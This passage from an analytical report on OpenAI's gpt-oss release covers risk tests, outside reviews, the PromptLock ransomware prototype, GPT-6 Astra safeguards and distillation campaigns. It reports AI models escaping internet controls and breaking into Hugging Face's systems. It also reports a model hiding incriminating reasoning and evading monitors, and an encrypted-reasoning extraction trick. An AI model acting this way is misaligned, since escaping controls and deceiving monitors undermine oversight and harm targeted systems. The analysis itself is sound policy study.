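OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools. This makes the comparison unequal, but mostly in a way that supports OpenAI's conclusion, since an attacker could also improve DeepSeek's or Moonshot's model. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss without fine-tuning or browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. The omission is also worrying, because if the rivals could have scored higher, the open models already in circulation were more dangerous than the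 study showed.

The result also depended on which open models were out at the time. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that they were competitive. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks, though gpt-oss itself was no safer than before.

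Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and answering a written question about a failed experiment is different from carrying out the experiment. In a discussion of Ryan Greenblatt's *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, a post about the gpt-oss tests, a commenter with laboratory experience stressed skills that are hard to write down, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample. Another commenter thought the model was much weaker than its benchmark scores suggested and posed almost no risk. Both objections are reasonable, and they make the scores uncertain in either direction.

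Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models in biology, but he did not think the tests ruled out High capability. He put the chance that the model would in retrospect count as High at perhaps 25%, and guessed that the release might cause around 2,000 additional deaths in expectation through bioterrorism. He still tentatively supported the release, because he expected it to save more lives in the long run, partly by helping safety research. His disagreement with OpenAI's reasoning does not depend on these guesses. He thought absolute risk mattered more than marginal risk if developers were to avoid a race to the bottom.

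Wallace and colleagues similarly warned that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability without any single one being a large advance. If ten models in a row each score three points above the last, every developer can truthfully call its own step small, but the tenth model is 30 points above where they started. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that small increases can compound. Gpt-oss has since become part of the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a later model's biological capabilities with those of 12 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and rates the later model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as limited.

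A comparison made on release day also cannot show how people will use a model later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point about DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its safeguards. The paper still recommends more testing the closer an open model comes to the most capable closed models, with the most intensive checks for a model that surpasses them.

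OpenAI's tests did not cover everything a real attacker could try. Its researchers acknowledged that their training data covered only some relevant skills and that more elaborate software tools might have raised the scores. Still, gpt-oss's developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) knew of no other frontier open-weight model for which this was true.

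### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

METR alone reported making 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. It wrote that OpenAI had indicated that it adopted nine, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. Either way, the changes were substantial. For example, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill on which its models were furthest behind human experts. It also fixed problems that had made models look better than they were on an earlier version of the protocol test.

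METR's most important remaining concern was the threshold for High. OpenAI has not published the scores that would put a model in that category. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders therefore can't check the first half of OpenAI's argument, that o3 was below High. METR described o3 as close to the threshold, since it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on the one about published lab protocols. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology.

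One reviewer recommended dropping the published-protocol test from the thresholds because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it provided a safety signal the other tests did not. That was probably the right decision for a test of laboratory skill, but it also shows how much the thresholds could depend on a single imperfect test.

METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, so its review was not an endorsement of the release. OpenAI had limited METR to recommendations that the company could carry out within 14 business days. It also did not ask METR to consider a case in which, for example, a biology start-up retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the result for others to build on. This is a notable gap, because a novice could download the improved model without millions of dollars or any machine-learning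 expertise. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account before publication. OpenAI asked for one material cut, a reference to an earlier draft of the study, and METR said its conclusions had not changed.

### Use that OpenAI cannot see

OpenAI does not offer the gpt-oss models through ChatGPT or its API. It says on its help page for the models that it does not receive the data people send to models they host themselves, unless they share it or use one of its "managed hosting partners". It does not explain there what it receives from those partners. People can report harmful content from the models through a form.

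Many users don't run the gpt-oss models themselves. OpenAI arranged for companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Together AI to offer them from the first day, and these companies can in principle log requests and close accounts much as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. But they may not have OpenAI's investigators or its contacts at other companies. A customer they ban can also download the same model and carry on, whereas OpenAI's 2024 argument for API access depended on banned users having no equal substitute.

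An apparent example of hidden misuse emerged three weeks after the release. On 26 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) reported finding "PromptLock", which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for unlocking them. PromptLock sent prewritten prompts to gpt-oss-20b, which produced small programs to search the victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them. The programs could differ each time, which makes such malware harder for security software to recognise. The malware could connect to a server where the attacker was running the model, so the model did not have to be on the victim's computer (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* pointed out that OpenAI could not report the operators because none of the requests passed through its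 servers.

PromptLock was an academic prototype with no criminal operators. ESET had not seen it in any real attack and suspected it was a proof of concept. The Bitcoin address in its prompts belonged to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor, so a criminal would have been unlikely to use it to collect a ransom. In early September ESET added that academic researchers had contacted it about a very similar prototype, and NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* confirmed that PromptLock came from New York University's engineering school. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, had built it to show that open models could write working ransomware components and keep an attack going without human involvement.

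PromptLock is therefore evidence of what someone can do with a small open model, not of what criminals were doing. It does not contradict the zero scores on OpenAI's simulated networks, where the model had to plan the attack and break in by itself. ESET found the malware because the NYU team had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, and ESET could tell from the code which model it used. A phishing email or fake news article written with a local copy of gpt-oss would contain no such clue.

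## How OpenAI's position changed between 2024 and 2026

Ten months after OpenAI commented to the NTIA, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been wrong about open source. What changed after that is less clear, because OpenAI had already told the government that it valued both open weights and API access.

### From "the wrong side of history" to gpt-oss

During a public Q&A on Reddit on 31 January 2025, a user asked Altman about releasing model weights. He replied that OpenAI was discussing it and said, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not its highest priority (Willison, 2025).

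DeepSeek had published the weights of its reasoning model R1 less than two weeks before, and Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked the remark to the shock this caused. In the same session, Altman conceded that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman*. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek might have stolen its intellectual property, a complaint that became much more prominent in 2026.

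On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. He promised extra safety work because people would modify the model after release. In July he postponed the release without setting a new date, saying that the company needed more safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI acted on half of its outside reviewers' recommendations before the release, so safety testing was probably a real reason for the delay.

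When gpt-oss came out in August, OpenAI said people could run and adapt it on their own hardware, and that it would help organisations without the budget for proprietary models. The company also wanted the world to have capable open models made in the United States. Later that month Altman told CNBC that the prospect of the world building mostly on Chinese open models had been a factor in the decision, though not the only one.

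OpenAI has not ended the Chinese lead in open models, if that was its aim. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, reported in August 2026 that in almost every month of the year the top Chinese open model was larger than anything an American laboratory released. It counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026).

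In October 2025 OpenAI released more open weights with gpt-oss-safeguard, two fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that classify content according to a policy the user writes. They help other companies filter harmful material but are not a new generation of general-purpose models. A year later, OpenAI's website still offered gpt-oss. By December 2026 the strongest American open model was Amazon's Ergo, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

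### Did OpenAI reverse itself?

OpenAI may have given up its 2024 position under competitive pressure, or it may have kept that position and applied it to a model it considered safe enough to publish.

| Issue | Comment, March 2024 | Release, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of open weights | The American ecosystem should have both open weights and APIs | OpenAI offered gpt-oss alongside its API models |
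| Safety tests | Developers should test feasible malicious modifications | OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might |
| Strongest models | API access only | API access only |
| Severe risk | OpenAI did not consider its own models especially risky | OpenAI judged gpt-oss below High and close to existing open models |
| Everyday misuse | OpenAI could find and ban hackers | OpenAI could not see or ban people running the model themselves |

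Competitive pressure explains the timing. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and it changed course within months of DeepSeek's success. But pressure alone does not explain why OpenAI then postponed the release and spent time and money trying to make its own model dangerous, why it kept o3 closed, or why it released GPT-5 only through ChatGPT and the API two days after gpt-oss.

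Continuity in OpenAI's position explains why it tested gpt-oss and kept its best models closed, but not why it released gpt-oss despite its earlier argument that API access helped it detect and stop hackers. Gpt-oss was better at reasoning than the models those hackers had used, and anyone could use it to debug a script or write a phishing email without an OpenAI account. OpenAI's fine-tuning study did not address this loss of misuse detection, because it tested for High capability, a threshold well above phishing. OpenAI also never published GPT-4's weights, even though it had not considered that model especially risky.

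Better substitutes for OpenAI's models might explain why its position changed. By August 2025 several capable Chinese models were available for download, so a hacker would have lost little if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss. OpenAI made this argument about biological risk, and it applies at least as well to phishing.

The most plausible account is that OpenAI kept its rule about severe risks but stopped treating everyday misuse as a reason to withhold a model, and that competition led it to act when it did. Altman later defended a similar tolerance for AI in general, arguing in October 2026 that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*).

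### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has been much stricter with its most capable models. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), its first Critical rating for any model.

A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack on a hardened web browser that ran commands on the user's computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full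 control. Gpt-oss, by comparison, had solved none of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's safeguards, then released it on 3 September. In OpenAI's tests of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made Astra refuse more kinds of request from accounts it considered high-risk, and looked for signs of misuse across those users' conversations. Checking several conversations together might catch cases like the supposed Hong Kong consultancy, whose individual requests looked ordinary. At first OpenAI allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

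OpenAI also monitors what the model itself does. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. For Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised.

These safeguards would not remain effective once the weights were public. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for High and Critical models, so OpenAI probably could not publish the weights of such a model without changing the framework. On this point, its 2026 position is close to its 2024 position.

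API access does not guarantee that the developer will notice everything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out sabotage. These tests concern a misbehaving model more than a malicious user, but they show that a developer can have complete logs and still misread them.

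### How much time withholding the weights buys

Open models catch up with closed models within a few months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the gap in general capability had averaged four months since January 2026. Raschka calculated that, as of 3 December, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models are slightly longer for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four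 to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap widened between July and October.

AISI got the lower figure from 70 short exercises and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks. It considered the network result weaker evidence because there were fewer networks to test on and they lacked active defenders. Its researchers had not tried to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. Safeguards barely hindered the researchers, who asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task.

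A gap in months is also a poor measure of how much better the closed models are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. If a gap of six or seven months also held for Astra, an open model would match it in about March or April 2027. This is a rough guess, since AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the largest recent jumps.

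Even a short delay can help if defenders use it well. AISI described the gap as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. OpenAI's plans for Daybreak Blue are based on the same reasoning, as was its 2024 comparison with responsible disclosure.

How much defenders gain depends on how fast they can install fixes. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to build attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. So a defender who finds a flaw early and publishes the fix may show attackers where to look before most users have the update.

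Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks people have exaggerated their danger. In the autumn of 2026 he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, had leaked as open weights in April. He believed that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level without causing a catastrophe. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, he returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for instance, the attacker must also get people to visit a malicious website.

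Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that such defences could stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, thought this overstated the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

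### Copying a model through its API

Withholding the weights also delays competitors less if they can learn from the API. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a common and legitimate technique, but OpenAI forbids customers from using it to copy its models. In February 2026, OpenAI complained to US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

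In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a more elaborate case. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company hides this text from users, partly because it can help others reproduce the model's abilities. The campaign's operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to turn it into plain text. They did not have to break the encryption or get into OpenAI's databases.

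OpenAI first saw a small amount of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. That averages only four prompts per user, so a single account would not have looked unusual. By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, for a core part of the activity, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company gave no technical evidence for this.

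US security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September, naming six Chinese companies that they said had collected billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai among them. Their open models are among those closest to the best American models, but it is hard to tell how much distillation contributed to their progress because these companies also do their own research.

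In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented adversarial distillation as a safety problem. A distilled model can acquire the original's skills without its safeguards, and its developer can then publish the weights. OpenAI trained copies of a small model on either Astra-level reasoning or summaries of it, and the copies trained on the full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, OpenAI said it had been banning thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts a week. OpenAI also asked Congress for legislation and stronger export controls.

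OpenAI reported that attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Hiding the reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but O’Shei (2026) objected in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers need to see it, because it is often where the first sign appears that an automated process is going wrong.

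Distillation weakens the case for API access, but it does not make open weights safer. A competitor can download open weights and have the original model immediately, whereas distilling a model through an API takes a good deal of work, produces an imperfect copy, and gives the developer a chance to notice and interfere.

### Commercial interest

OpenAI also has a financial reason to prefer the API, since free models that perform nearly as well threaten its sales. On 14 October 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Dublin that companies using Chinese models should think about safety and security, and that for cybersecurity "you want to be on more Western models". She also discussed selling cybersecurity products, which OpenAI sees as a possible source of growth. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology-industry representative, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that commercial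 competition was "undoubtedly" a factor in her remarks.

He is probably right, though Friar was distinguishing between Western and Chinese models, not between closed and open ones. A company could follow her advice by running gpt-oss on its own computers. Commercial interest can also favour open weights, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2024.

The case for API access has support beyond OpenAI's own claims. AISI, which sells no models, agreed with OpenAI about the control developers lose by publishing weights. CDT had made the same point while defending openness. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra also cost it money. It delayed the release, paid for the extra computing that monitoring requires, and warned customers that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

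OpenAI's financial interest is a better reason to doubt claims that only the company can check, such as its attribution of the July campaign to Moonshot or the 0.2% success rate in its own extraction tests.
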